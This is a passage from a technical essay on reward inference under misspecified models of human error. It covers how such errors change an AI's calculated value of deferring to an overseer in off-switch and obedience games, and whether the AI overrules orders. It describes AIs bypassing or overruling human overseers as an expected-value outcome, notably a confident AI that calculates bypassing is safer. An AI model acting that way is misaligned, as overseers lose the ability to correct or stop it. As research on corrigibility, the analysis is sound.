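Suppose Rob assumes that Alice follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The table shows the values Rob infers if she actually chooses in some other way. The value of no booking is set at zero.

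| How Alice really chooses | Hotel | Guesthouse | No booking | Utilities Rob infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann with β = 4 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 2.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Best option 80% of the time, otherwise one of the other two at random | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.1, 0, 0 |
| Better lodging of those she notices, but she usually misses the hotel | 30% | 63% | 7% | 1.5, 2.2, 0 |

In the first row, Rob infers every utility to be a quarter of its true size, which leaves the ranking of policies intact. In the second, it correctly ranks the hotel first but rates the guesthouse no better than nothing, so it will be no help if the hotel is full. In the third, it gets even the best option wrong.

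Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model behaves like this in general. It guarantees the right best policies for people who give every action some probability and whose likeliest actions are always the best ones. In symbols, a person with policy π must satisfy

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q*(s, a) in every state s,

where Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. This class is large, and no one outside it has the guarantee.

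The inferred ranking of all policies stays correct only if the noise model is wrong about nothing but the noise level. The true level may depend on what the person wants, but it must be the same in every state. If Alice chooses carefully by day and carelessly at night, Rob will infer that her choices at night matter less to her than they do. Rob will still find the best action in each state, but it may misjudge whether to give up something in the morning for something at night.

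Skalse and Abate explain in their longer 2024 paper why inference can tolerate a wrong noise level. If a model's predictions changed smoothly with the rewards but didn't depend on their scale, shrinking any reward function towards zero would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the model would predict that everyone behaves like a person who cares about nothing. A useful smooth model therefore has to respond to scale, and a mistake about scale doesn't change the ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with rewards that have to carry over to new environments, also relies on the fact that an expert with an unexpected noise level looks just like one with a rescaled reward.

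An AI that assumes a person never errs will misidentify her best actions if she behaves at all differently from that model, because the model matches each pattern of behaviour to exactly one set of best actions. For example, if Alice takes the guesthouse by mistake once in a hundred trips, the AI has to conclude that the guesthouse is as good as the hotel.

The causal entropy model, in which people also value varying their actions, falls in between. It still recovers the full ranking if the weight on variety is wrong, but not if there is any other mistake. Confusing this model with the Boltzmann model can even change which policy the AI infers is best. Suppose one road leads to a single café worth 1, and another leads to ten cafés worth 0 each. To someone who puts a weight of 1 on variety, the ten together are worth ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and she takes the second road 79% of the time. An AI that assumed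 Boltzmann behaviour would infer that she prefers the cafés worth 0 and send her there.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

All these guarantees require the AI to know how the person discounts the future and what results they expect from each action. Under any of the standard models, the guarantees no longer hold if the AI is wrong about either.

On Alice's walk from the station, the park has a value of 1 and then 4, while the road has a value of 3 and then 1. The park is better by 0.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, but the road is better at 0.5. Suppose 0.9 is the right measure of her interests, but she chooses short-sightedly, as if it were 0.5. She then takes the road more often than the park, and an AI that assumes she discounts at 0.9 infers that the road is better for her.

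Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to an inferred reward function that bears almost no relation to the true one. In 2023, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results.

Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Rob assumes it is 0.89. One reward function that fits her walks perfectly under Rob's assumption gives the road its true rewards but gives the park 182.59 for entering and −200 for leaving. At 0.89, these rewards make the park better by 0.7, which matches her choices. If Rob keeps using 0.89 on the same walk, the two mistakes cancel and it still chooses the park. But if someone corrects the discount factor to 0.9 and keeps the rewards, the road comes out better by 1.31 and Rob chooses it instead.

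Rewards of that size are unrealistic for a walk. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the park's advantage by at most 0.2, too little to reverse a preference of 0.7. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some reward functions may restore a guarantee, but a designer then has to be sure that the true one has not been excluded.

Their example of wrong dynamics is a grid where a move goes straight if the floor is dry, but is equally likely to go straight or to either diagonal if the floor is slippery. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each right diagonal. Both give the same rewards with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On a slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under either function, but on a dry floor it earns 1 under the first and −1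 under the second. An observer who wrongly thinks the floor is slippery can therefore watch someone who loves going right and infer a reward function that, on the real floor, favours going left.

### Small errors that reverse the answer

A test that only classifies reward functions as equivalent or not can't distinguish a trivial mistake from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper measures the distance between reward functions with a *STARC metric*. The metric removes everything in each function that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, rescales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in reverse order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

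The distance limits how much a person can lose when an AI swaps one policy for another that it considers at least as good:

loss ≤ K × (value of the best policy − value of the worst) × distance,

where K is a constant for the environment. For a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models can't guarantee any distance below 0.5. A third theorem is more sweeping. If the person's behaviour differs even slightly from what the AI's model predicts, no model that changes smoothly with the rewards can guarantee any distance below 1.

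This happens because Alice is nearly indifferent. If the hotel is worth 0.02β more to her than no booking, she picks it 50.5% of the time. If some quirk lowers that to 49.5%, Rob will infer that the hotel is worth 0.02β less than no booking. The distance is then 1, the largest possible, even though she can lose at most 0.02β, because the metric measures her loss relative to the total at stake, which is also tiny here.

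Ruling out small reward functions doesn't remove the problem. A large reward function can consist almost entirely of rewards that cancel along every path, like the gain and loss in the park, so that only a tiny remainder determines the behaviour.

### Conditions under which the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, represent the reward function with one or more numbers θ and ask how far the inferred θ is from the true one. They measure the error in the noise model by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability. If someone takes an option 83% of the time and the model predicts 88%, the divergence is about 0.01.

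They first show that when actions vary continuously, for any dataset and any divergence above zero, they can construct a person who is that close to the AI's model but whose θ is far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better when θ is near 0, and high numbers are better when it is near 1. The person follows the Boltzmann model with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, a tiny interval around the number 1 becomes a billion times more attractive. The AI's model omits this exception, so from a single choice of the number 1, the AI infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0.

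If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence is only about 0.006. But such a person would choose a number inside it only about 3 times in 10,000, so the AI has to be very unlucky in the choices it observes. Hong and colleagues require every observed action to be the person's most likely one, but when there is a continuum of actions, even the most likely one can be extremely rare. They call the construction adversarial and don't expect it in practice.

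Their good news is a limit on the average error:

E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

It requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere with curvature of at least c. Once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again at higher θ. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that breaks this condition, because going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

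The proof is short when data is unlimited. The AI picks the θ that makes the data most probable under its model. On average, this θ can fit better than the true θ by at most the KL divergence, because no model fits better than the true probabilities. If the chosen θ is at distance d from the true one, the curvature means that it fits better by at least cd²/2. So d² is at most 2/c times the divergence. Hong and colleagues assume the curvature for the person too, but this proof requires it only in the AI's own model, where the designers can check it.

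The limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The limit can be loose. For a logistic choice between two options that differ by up to 5β, c is about 0.0066, and a divergence of 0.01 guarantees only that the error is below about 1.7β. c shrinks as the differences between options grow relative to the noise, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that the faultless model is not robust to any misspecification.

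Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause:

KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

For five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model that gives all five actions equal probability cannot have a divergence above 1.6, so the bound is uninformative here. The case for optimism depends more on their experiments.

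Some of these experiments used grids of 8 by 4 squares with lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth 3, where moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer had to infer the value of the goal. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of going astray or discounted the future too heavily. Other experiments used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 actions by simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning the game.

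Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a simplified version of the game, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The team trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the observer's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation. In all these experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model matched the player's behaviour more closely, and small differences between the two never produced large errors.

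The human test is less demanding than it sounds, because each improved model was a mixture that contained the right answer. The observer also had only one number to infer in every experiment, either a goal value or a pad position, so the offsetting rewards behind Skalse and Abate's reversals could not arise.

### A short-sighted walker

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including logistic noise, over-optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. When the observer knew which kind a person had and how strong it was, seven of the eight could reveal more about the person's rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did.

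In one simulation, a driver with one of four possible reward functions merged into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about the reward function from watching. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their priorities.

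Chan and colleagues measure success by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. Giving four reward functions equal probability yields a log loss of 1.386. The observer's log loss was 1.383 for the driver with the longest horizon and 0.690 for the one with the shortest.

They also built a gridworld, a five-by-five sheet of ice with holes and two rewards worth up to 4 each. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A far-sighted walker goes around a hole to the far reward in both cases, so her route doesn't show what the near one is worth. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so her route reveals its value.

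The same short-sightedness misleads an observer who doesn't know about it. A walker who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the near reward and heads for it. A robot that assumes the walker's behaviour is Boltzmann concludes that the near reward can't be worth much less than the far one.

A simplified version without the ice, the holes or the distances shows how much damage this does. Each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, and all 25 combinations are equally likely at first. The walker goes to the near reward whenever it is worth at least 1. The Boltzmann robot assumes β = 1. The last column averages over the 20 combinations in which she goes to the near reward.

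| What the robot does | Probability it gives to the truth when far = 4 and near = 1 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her | 4% | 3.22 |
| Knows that she sees only the near reward | 5% | 3.00 |
| Assumes Boltzmann behaviour, one trip | 0.4% | 3.31 |
| Assumes Boltzmann behaviour, three trips | 0.0015% | 4.31 |

After one trip, the Boltzmann robot's estimate of the person's values is less accurate than if it hadn't watched, and every further trip increases its confidence in the wrong values. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann behaviour could be worse than learning nothing, and that this mistake did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

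An approximate model of the person's irrationality often removed most of the error in the inferred values. In many cases, knowing the kind of irrationality but not its degree let the observer do much better than it did with the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a person judges an AI's code and misses a security flaw. An analyst who knows what the person believes about the code can still recover the person's values from the feedback.

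### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues measure the error in θ, so a small preference that flips sign counts as a small error. Skalse and Abate measure the loss relative to the amount at stake, so the same flip counts as a complete reversal. They object to distances like Hong and colleagues' because doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing the ranking of policies. This objection is sound for choosing a policy, but an AI that has to weigh one decision against another also needs to know how much each is worth.

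The two sides also allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single θ, which excludes the enormous offsetting rewards that fit Alice's walks. Skalse and Abate require the guarantee to hold for every reward function. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) is closer to Hong and colleagues because it limits the size of the rewards. It finds that the bias from wrong beliefs about the environment shrinks with the square root of the error in those beliefs.

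The optimistic results are the better guide for an AI that infers a few numbers and acts in the same environment where it watched the person. The main danger for such an AI is a large, systematic error like the walker's, which changes what the person is most likely to do. An AI that uses the inferred rewards in a new environment is much less protected from errors in the noise model. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments magnify small differences in rewards, so they can't put an upper limit on the loss without knowing the new environment.

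### Preference data for language models

When people compare chatbot responses, the weak point is the logistic link between how much better one response is than the other and how often people choose it. These comparisons usually don't involve a discount factor, so errors in it are rarely a concern.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two improvements to a response: removing an obvious spelling error, and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response each time, so a Bradley–Terry fit treats the improvements as equally important. The fit identifies the better response in each pair but gets the size of the improvement wrong, as in the second row of Alice's table. In the paper's experiments, the Bradley–Terry assumption did not hold, and it predicted people's direct ratings poorly.

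Sometimes even the direction of an inferred preference is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, two of which share a trait. The average log odds favour the two with the trait, but their fitted scores are lower on average than those of the other two. One response with the trait beats one without it 98% of the time. This result dominates the average log odds, whereas the fit balances it against comparisons that point the other way.

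A reward model can also be accurate on ordinary responses but very inaccurate on the ones that training comes to favour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this danger.

| Type | Share before training | Users accept | Score from the reward model | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| B | 49.5% | 20% | 0 | 2% |
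| C | 1% | 10% | 3 | 73% |

Before training, the reward model scores the better response higher in 96% of comparisons between responses of different types. Training multiplies each type's share of responses by exp(score/λ), then rescales the shares to total 100%. A smaller λ lets training change the chatbot more. At λ = 0.4, type C, which was rare before training, dominates, and the share of responses that users accept falls from 50% to 27%.

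## How a wrong noise model changes the calculated benefit of override

An AI that misjudges how people make mistakes may also misjudge whether to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated Δ for an AI that knows the human's noise level, and left the effects of a wrong noise model to future work. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the AI knows the noise level, along with the distribution from which the human's utilities are drawn, though they doubt that a real AI would know that distribution.

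Without that knowledge, the *calculated* Δ can differ from the *true* Δ. The calculated Δ comes from the noise model the AI assumes, while the true Δ uses the same beliefs about U but the overseer's real chances of approving each action. The AI acts on the sign of the calculated Δ, so it decides correctly if the two have the same sign, however much they differ in size.

If the calculated Δ and the true Δ have different signs, the AI makes one of two mistakes. When the calculated Δ is negative and the true one is positive, the AI bypasses a useful overseer and forgoes the true Δ. When the calculated Δ is positive and the true one is negative, it defers to an overseer whose corrections do more harm than good on average, and loses the absolute value of the true Δ.

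"Harmful" here assumes that the AI's beliefs about U are correct. If the AI is overconfident, an overseer who looks harmful by this measure may be badly needed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the reward function itself can also remove an AI's reason to obey a shutdown command.

### The wrong noise level

For the Gaussian overseer and an AI whose beliefs about U have μ = 1 and σ = 2, Δ is 0.17 if the noise level τ is 2 and −0.06 if it is 4. An AI that assumes τ is 4 when it is 2 acts without asking and forgoes 0.17, while one that makes the opposite error asks and loses 0.06. Acting without asking is the worse mistake here, but asking can be worse under other beliefs about U.

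| μ | σ | Δ if τ = 2 | Δ if τ = 4 | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 | −0.06 | Bypassing |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.04 | −0.22 | Deferring |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.02 | −0.18 | Deferring |
| 1 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | Neither changes the decision |
| 2 | 2 | −0.04 | −0.33 | Neither changes the decision |

The second and third rows describe AIs that are surer of their plans, so they have less to gain from a good overseer and more to lose from a bad one. In the last two rows, the AI decides correctly whichever noise level it assumes. With σ = 2, confusing the two levels matters only if μ is between about 0.82 and 1.73, and the two mistakes are equally harmful when μ is about 1.17.

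Under Gaussian noise, Δ always falls as τ rises. It starts at min(G, L) for a faultless overseer and approaches −|μ|/2 as her answers become random. The AI can therefore lose at most min(G, L) by wrongly bypassing her and at most |μ|/2 by wrongly deferring to her. For μ = 1 and σ = 2, these limits are 0.40 for bypassing and 0.50 for deferring. For μ = 20 and σ = 10, they are less than 0.1 for bypassing and 10 for deferring. A confident AI that has any serious doubt about its overseer will therefore calculate that bypassing her is safer.

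An AI that is unsure of the noise level should average the values of Δ, weighted by how likely each level is. In the first row, it should ask when the chance that τ is 2 rather than 4 is at least 27%. In the second row, that chance must be at least 83%.

All these figures stay the same if μ is negative, but bypassing the overseer then means the AI shuts itself down unprompted. She loses some good the action might have done, and that loss is usually easier to put right than the effects of an action she would have stopped.

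The two mistakes also differ in how easily the AI can discover them. If it bypasses the overseer, it never sees her answers and can't learn that she was more reliable than it thought. Deferring lets it see her answers, but it may not learn much from them. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, she approves 64% of proposals at τ = 2 and 59% at τ = 4, and the AI would need several hundred decisions to tell those rates apart.

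### Why the unit of utility doesn't matter

In these examples the AI had the right μ and σ but the wrong τ. If it learned all three from the same choices, a mistake about τ may do no harm because, as in Luce's model, choices determine utilities only relative to the noise level. For the same reason, *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) fixes the noise scale instead of estimating it.

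Multiplying μ, σ and τ by the same number multiplies Δ by that number. In the Gaussian formula, μ/s stays the same and each term grows in proportion. Δ scales the same way under logistic noise, and in any model where the chance of approval depends only on U divided by the noise level.

Suppose Alice's past choices show that μ is half of τ and that σ equals τ. If Rob assumes τ = 2, it concludes that μ = 1 and σ = 2, and calculates a Δ of 0.17. If τ is really 4, then μ is 2, σ is 4 and the true Δ is 0.34. Rob's figure is half the true value, but it has the right sign, so Rob still makes the right decision, which is to ask.

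The AI that assumed τ = 4 in the first row of the table went wrong because it had the wrong ratio of noise to utility. Rob uses the wrong unit but has the right ratio, which protects against this error. There are several ways to lose this protection.

### Overrides made under pressure

Rob learns the ratio that held when Alice made her earlier choices. She may have compared hotels unhurriedly at her desk, but she has to answer Rob's question on a railway platform with two minutes to spare. Benavoli and colleagues give time pressure as a typical reason why people choose at random.

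If τ is 2 at the desk and 4 on the platform, Rob calculates Δ as 0.17, but its true value is −0.06. With these beliefs, Rob should ask only if her answers on the platform are less than about 1.7 times as noisy as her choices at the desk. This limit is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the unit Rob uses for utility.

The difference can also go the other way. Someone may click through a hundred comparisons carelessly but think hard before switching a machine off. An AI that applies the noise level from the comparisons to her shutdown decisions will underrate her as an overseer and may bypass her.

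In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue that each kind of feedback needs its own noise level. One kind is the emergency stop, which they model as a noisy choice of where to halt a robot on its planned path. In their user study, seven people compared paths across a grid almost perfectly, but had more trouble steering paths themselves with controls that slipped.

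A robot learned people's goals better when it estimated the noise in each person's steering than when it used a default noise level. Estimating the noise made little difference for the comparisons. The seven people made no emergency stops, so the study doesn't show how reliable people are when they halt a machine, which is what an AI most needs to know about human noise when deciding whether to defer.

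### A cost in fixed units

The scale also matters when asking Alice has a downside. Suppose Rob has the right ratios but assumes τ = 2 and calculates a Δ of 0.17, when τ is really 4 and the true Δ is 0.34. If interrupting Alice lowers utility by 0.25, Rob won't ask, although asking would have produced a net gain of 0.09.

Benavoli and colleagues run into this problem when they add a penalty for messages to their game. Comparisons give the AI no absolute scale, so they set the penalty as a fraction of the value of the status quo. In their risotto example, this puts the penalty on a "taste" scale. If the AI gets the unit wrong, the penalty changes in proportion, so the decision stays the same.

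This works only if the fraction is right. Rob could estimate it by watching Alice make choices that involve an interruption, such as whether to leave a meeting to change a booking herself. He could then measure the interruption in the same unit as the hotel, provided she makes those choices with the same amount of noise.

### A prior that sets the scale

An AI may also start with beliefs about how large utilities are likely to be. Suppose a booking is worth either +1 or −1 to Alice. Rob is 80% sure it is worth +1, and then sees her refuse it once. Her errors are logistic, and if Rob asks again, she will judge the booking afresh.

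| | Rob assumes β = 0.5 | Rob assumes β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice answers wrongly | 12% | 38% |
| Probability that the booking is good, given her refusal | 35% | 71% |
| Calculated Δ | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| What Rob does | Asks again | Books without asking |

The noise level now affects the calculation twice, since it determines both how much Rob learns from the first refusal and how much Rob expects to gain from a second answer. If β is really 0.5 and Rob assumes 2, Rob makes a booking worth −0.30 on average when asking would have been worth 0.23, losing 0.53. This loss is larger than the true Δ because the wrong noise level also gave Rob the wrong beliefs about U. If β is really 2 and Rob assumes 0.5, Rob loses only 0.09.

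The two columns differ because the booking's value is fixed at +1 or −1. If Rob had known only that the booking was worth 2β or −2β, the columns would have matched, except for the unit in which Rob measured Δ.

### Theorem 5 of *Should Robots be Obedient?*

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a result that depends on the same distinction. They study a robot that receives an order at each step, estimates what the person wants from all the orders so far, and then takes the action that seems best, even if the person ordered a different one. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the person chooses orders with logistic noise.

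They compare two ways of estimating the weights. A *maximum-likelihood* robot picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. A *Bayesian* robot starts with a prior over the weights, updates it on the orders, and acts on the average weights under the updated distribution. They show in Theorem 5 that a wrong noise level never changes what the maximum-likelihood robot does but can change what the Bayesian robot does.

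The probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by β, so a maximum-likelihood robot that assumes twice the true β estimates weights twice as large. This doubles the value of every action, so the same action remains best. A Bayesian robot's prior doesn't scale with β, so the more noise the robot assumes, the more its estimate depends on the prior rather than the orders.

Milli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method that amounts to maximum likelihood with β set to 1, works well in practice. They also see it as a reason to prefer such approximations to the Bayesian policy, which is optimal only when its model is right.

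Rob can act the same under every noise level and still act badly. In the booking example, a maximum-likelihood Rob concludes from the single refusal that the booking is bad, whichever β it assumes, so it shuts down and gets 0. Asking again would have been worth 0.23 if β is 0.5, and booking would have been worth 0.42 if β is 2.

The theorem doesn't give the AI a reason to accept a binding override either. A maximum-likelihood AI keeps only a point estimate, so it never expects to gain by deferring to someone who errs. The robot in the paper can still obey because it hears each order before it acts, whereas the AI in the off-switch game has to commit before hearing the order.

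### Which way to err

When the noise level is uncertain, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the side of treating people as less reliable. In their simulations, assuming too little noise harmed the robot's estimate of the reward function more than assuming too much.

They explain this with a limit on how probable a mistake can be. If a person has noise level β, the probability that she makes a mistake that lowers her reward by d is at most e^(−d/β). Suppose she makes one that lowers it by 5. If the robot assumes β = 1, her choice has a probability below 1% under the true reward function, so the robot nearly rules that function out. If the robot assumes β = 5, the limit is 37%, and the true function remains plausible.

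This is good advice for learning what someone wants, but it can be bad advice for deciding whether to ask her. Rob made the booking over Alice's refusal because he assumed too much noise in her choices, which led to a loss of 0.53.

A designer could try to combine the advantages of both values by having Rob assume β = 2 when it learns from her past choices and β = 0.5 when it predicts her next answer. Rob would then calculate a Δ of 0.17 and ask her. The most this can lose is 0.09, which happens if β is really 2 in both cases.

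Neth doubts that designers can secure deference by giving an AI a false model of people. An AI that couldn't conceive of people sending misleading signals would be bad at many real tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, so companies would be unlikely to use it for anything important. Neth adds that a wrong model can cause an AI to stop deferring. The first objection is strong against an AI that believes people never err, but weaker against one that leans towards trusting its overseer when it has little evidence about her reliability.

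### Errors of the wrong kind

An AI that knows exactly how often an overseer errs can still misjudge her if it is wrong about when she errs. Suppose Alice fails to reject 10% of bad proposals but never rejects a good one, as can happen when Rob continues unless she objects. Rob is 90% confident, with G = 40.5 and L = 0.5, so acting without asking is worth G − L = 40.

| How Rob describes her errors | Calculated value of deferring | What Rob does |
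|---|---|---|
| She approves 10% of bad proposals and never rejects a good one (correct) | 40.45 | Asks |
| She is wrong about 10% of all proposals | 36.40 | Acts without asking |
| She is wrong about 1% of all proposals | 40.09 | Asks |

The second description applies her error rate on bad proposals to good ones as well. Rob then expects her to reject one good proposal in ten and lose a tenth of a large gain, which she never does. The third description uses her overall error rate, which is 1% because one proposal in ten is bad and she misses one in ten of those. It leads to the right decision, but it gives Δ as 0.09 instead of the true 0.45. If the act of asking reduced utility by 0.2, Rob would wrongly decide not to ask.

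The overall rate also depends on the proposals Rob used to measure it. If Rob tested Alice on a set in which half the proposals were bad, she would have been wrong 5% of the time. When he applies this rate to the real proposals, he calculates a Δ of −1.55 and bypasses her, though she behaved no differently in the test. With these values of G and L, Rob reaches the right decision only if fewer than about 12% of the test proposals were bad.

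Confusing the two kinds of error causes a larger loss in the other direction. If Alice rejects 10% of good proposals and never approves a bad one, the true Δ is −3.55. If Rob assumes that her only errors are approvals of bad proposals, it calculates +0.45, so it asks.

Errors may also depend on how much is at stake. Suppose Alice's errors are logistic with β = 2, and the booking is again equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. She is then wrong about 2.8% of proposals. If errors were equally common at all stakes, Rob should stop asking her once her error rate reached 1.2%, less than half that rate. But the true Δ here is 0.44, close to the 0.5 that a faultless Alice would give.

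| What Rob assumes | Calculated Δ |
|---|---|
| She errs on 2.8% of proposals, whatever the stakes | −0.63 |
| She rejects 1.5% of good proposals and approves 14% of bad ones, whatever the stakes | −0.19 |
| Logistic errors with β = 2 (correct) | 0.44 |

Even with separate error rates for good and bad proposals, Rob gets the sign of the benefit wrong, because nearly all the good bookings she rejects are ones she would barely have enjoyed. With logistic errors, she could be wrong almost 8% of the time before Rob did better by not asking.

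An AI will make the opposite mistake if it assumes logistic errors when large stakes cause the errors. Suppose large proposals frighten Alice, so she rejects one in five of those worth more than 80 to her. She judges everything else perfectly. Her overall error rate is only 2%, but the true Δ is −1.2. An AI that assumed logistic noise with the same error rate would calculate a Δ of 0.47 and defer.

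Economists have had similar trouble with assumptions about where noise is greatest. *Time will tell* (2018) stresses that nobody can observe the distribution of the noise. It cites a dataset in which alternatives to expected utility theory fitted better when the noise was assumed to be the same for every choice, but not when it was allowed to vary.

### Features the AI doesn't know about

Some apparent errors are good decisions made for reasons that the AI can't represent. Suppose Rob describes hotels only by price, and assumes that Alice's utility either rises or falls steadily with it. Alice orders Rob to choose the middle-priced of three hotels because it is quiet. Under Rob's assumption, either the cheapest or the most expensive hotel must be the best, so no preference that Rob can attribute to her explains the order. Milli and colleagues prove that the kind of robot they model never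 follows such an order, whatever method it uses to estimate the weights.

Simulations tested what happens when a robot has the wrong list of features. Each simulated person had random weights on 10 features and, at every step, ordered the robot to take one of 10 actions, with logistic noise at β = 2. The robot estimated these weights by maximum likelihood, but some versions lacked features that the person cared about, and others had extra, irrelevant features.

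| The robot's features | Obedience, compared with the right list | Result for the person, compared with blind obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower | Can be worse |
| Some irrelevant ones added | Higher | Better |

A robot with surplus features has more ways to explain an order as a sensible choice, so it follows orders more often. It also has the relevant features, and with enough orders it learns that the others don't matter. A robot that lacks a relevant feature can never learn the right weights and may confidently overrule good orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

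The simulated people fitted the robot's noise model perfectly and the features varied independently, so the simulations are little evidence of how large the effect would be with real people. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because a missing feature looks like noise to the robot. Suppose Rob can see part of what makes a hotel good for Alice, and its beliefs about the value of that part have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The rest of the value depends on how quiet the street is, which Rob doesn't record, and has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.73. Alice considers both parts and never errs.

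| | σ | τ | How often she approves | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2 | 0 | 69% | 0.40 |
| Rob's model | 1 | 1.73 | 69% | −0.13 |

Rob's model predicts her behaviour perfectly, even among hotels that look the same to Rob. But Rob attributes to error all the variation in her choices that comes from the street, so it bypasses an overseer who is always right and loses 0.40. If the second row were true and Rob attributed her errors to a concern about the street that she doesn't have, it would defer to her and lose 0.13.

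## Why learning more about values can weaken deference

An AI with a good noise model can treat a person's overrides as evidence about what she wants. But the same model lets it learn from all her other choices, and it may eventually know her values so well that it learns little from her overrides. Any mistakes she makes will then count against deferring to her.

As the AI learns, σ in the formula Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction) falls towards zero and μ approaches the true value of U. If the overseer sometimes errs, the first term vanishes and deferring leads to a loss of |U| times the chance that she decides wrongly, the same as for an AI that is certain. The table gives Δ under Gaussian noise when μ = 1.

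| The AI's uncertainty σ | Δ with a faultless overseer | Δ with an overseer at τ = 1 | Highest τ at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.15 | 0.06 |

The tolerable noise level falls faster than the uncertainty σ. When σ is small, the tolerable level is about σ²/|μ|, so halving σ cuts it to roughly a quarter.

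The loss from deferring can still be small. Suppose the AI started with μ = 1 and σ = 2 and has since learned U exactly. Averaged over the values U might have had, the AI would achieve 1.40 by acting only when U is positive and 1.32 by always asking an overseer with τ = 1. The difference is only 0.08 per decision because the overseer errs mostly when U is close to zero and little is at stake.

### Obedience falls as the robot learns

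Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for their robot, which hears each order before it acts. The Bayesian version, which acts on the average of its beliefs, is the best possible (Theorem 1). It can always follow the order, so on average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys.

By Theorem 3, the best robot always obeys if and only if the person never errs. If the person never errs, their order is the best action under every set of values the robot still considers possible, so it is also best under the average of those values.

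By Theorem 2, if a robot's estimate of the person's values converges on the truth, its choices eventually become as good as those of a person who makes no mistakes. The share of orders it follows then approaches the share that are optimal.

Suppose Alice either always prefers quiet hotels to central ones or always prefers central ones, and Rob initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. She orders one kind for each trip and names the wrong one 20% of the time. Rob's best policy is to book the kind she has ordered most often so far, including her latest order.

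| Orders Rob has heard | Chance that Rob follows the latest order | Chance that Rob picks the kind she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 84% | 90% |
| 7 | 81% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 100% |

A robot that always obeyed would be right 80% of the time, no matter how many orders it heard. Milli and colleagues point out that a robot that can overrule people eventually gains more from doing so when they give worse orders, but it also learns more slowly from those orders.

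All three theorems assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues warn that if the model is wrong, the advantage of autonomy can become "rebellion regret".

### The objection from future learning

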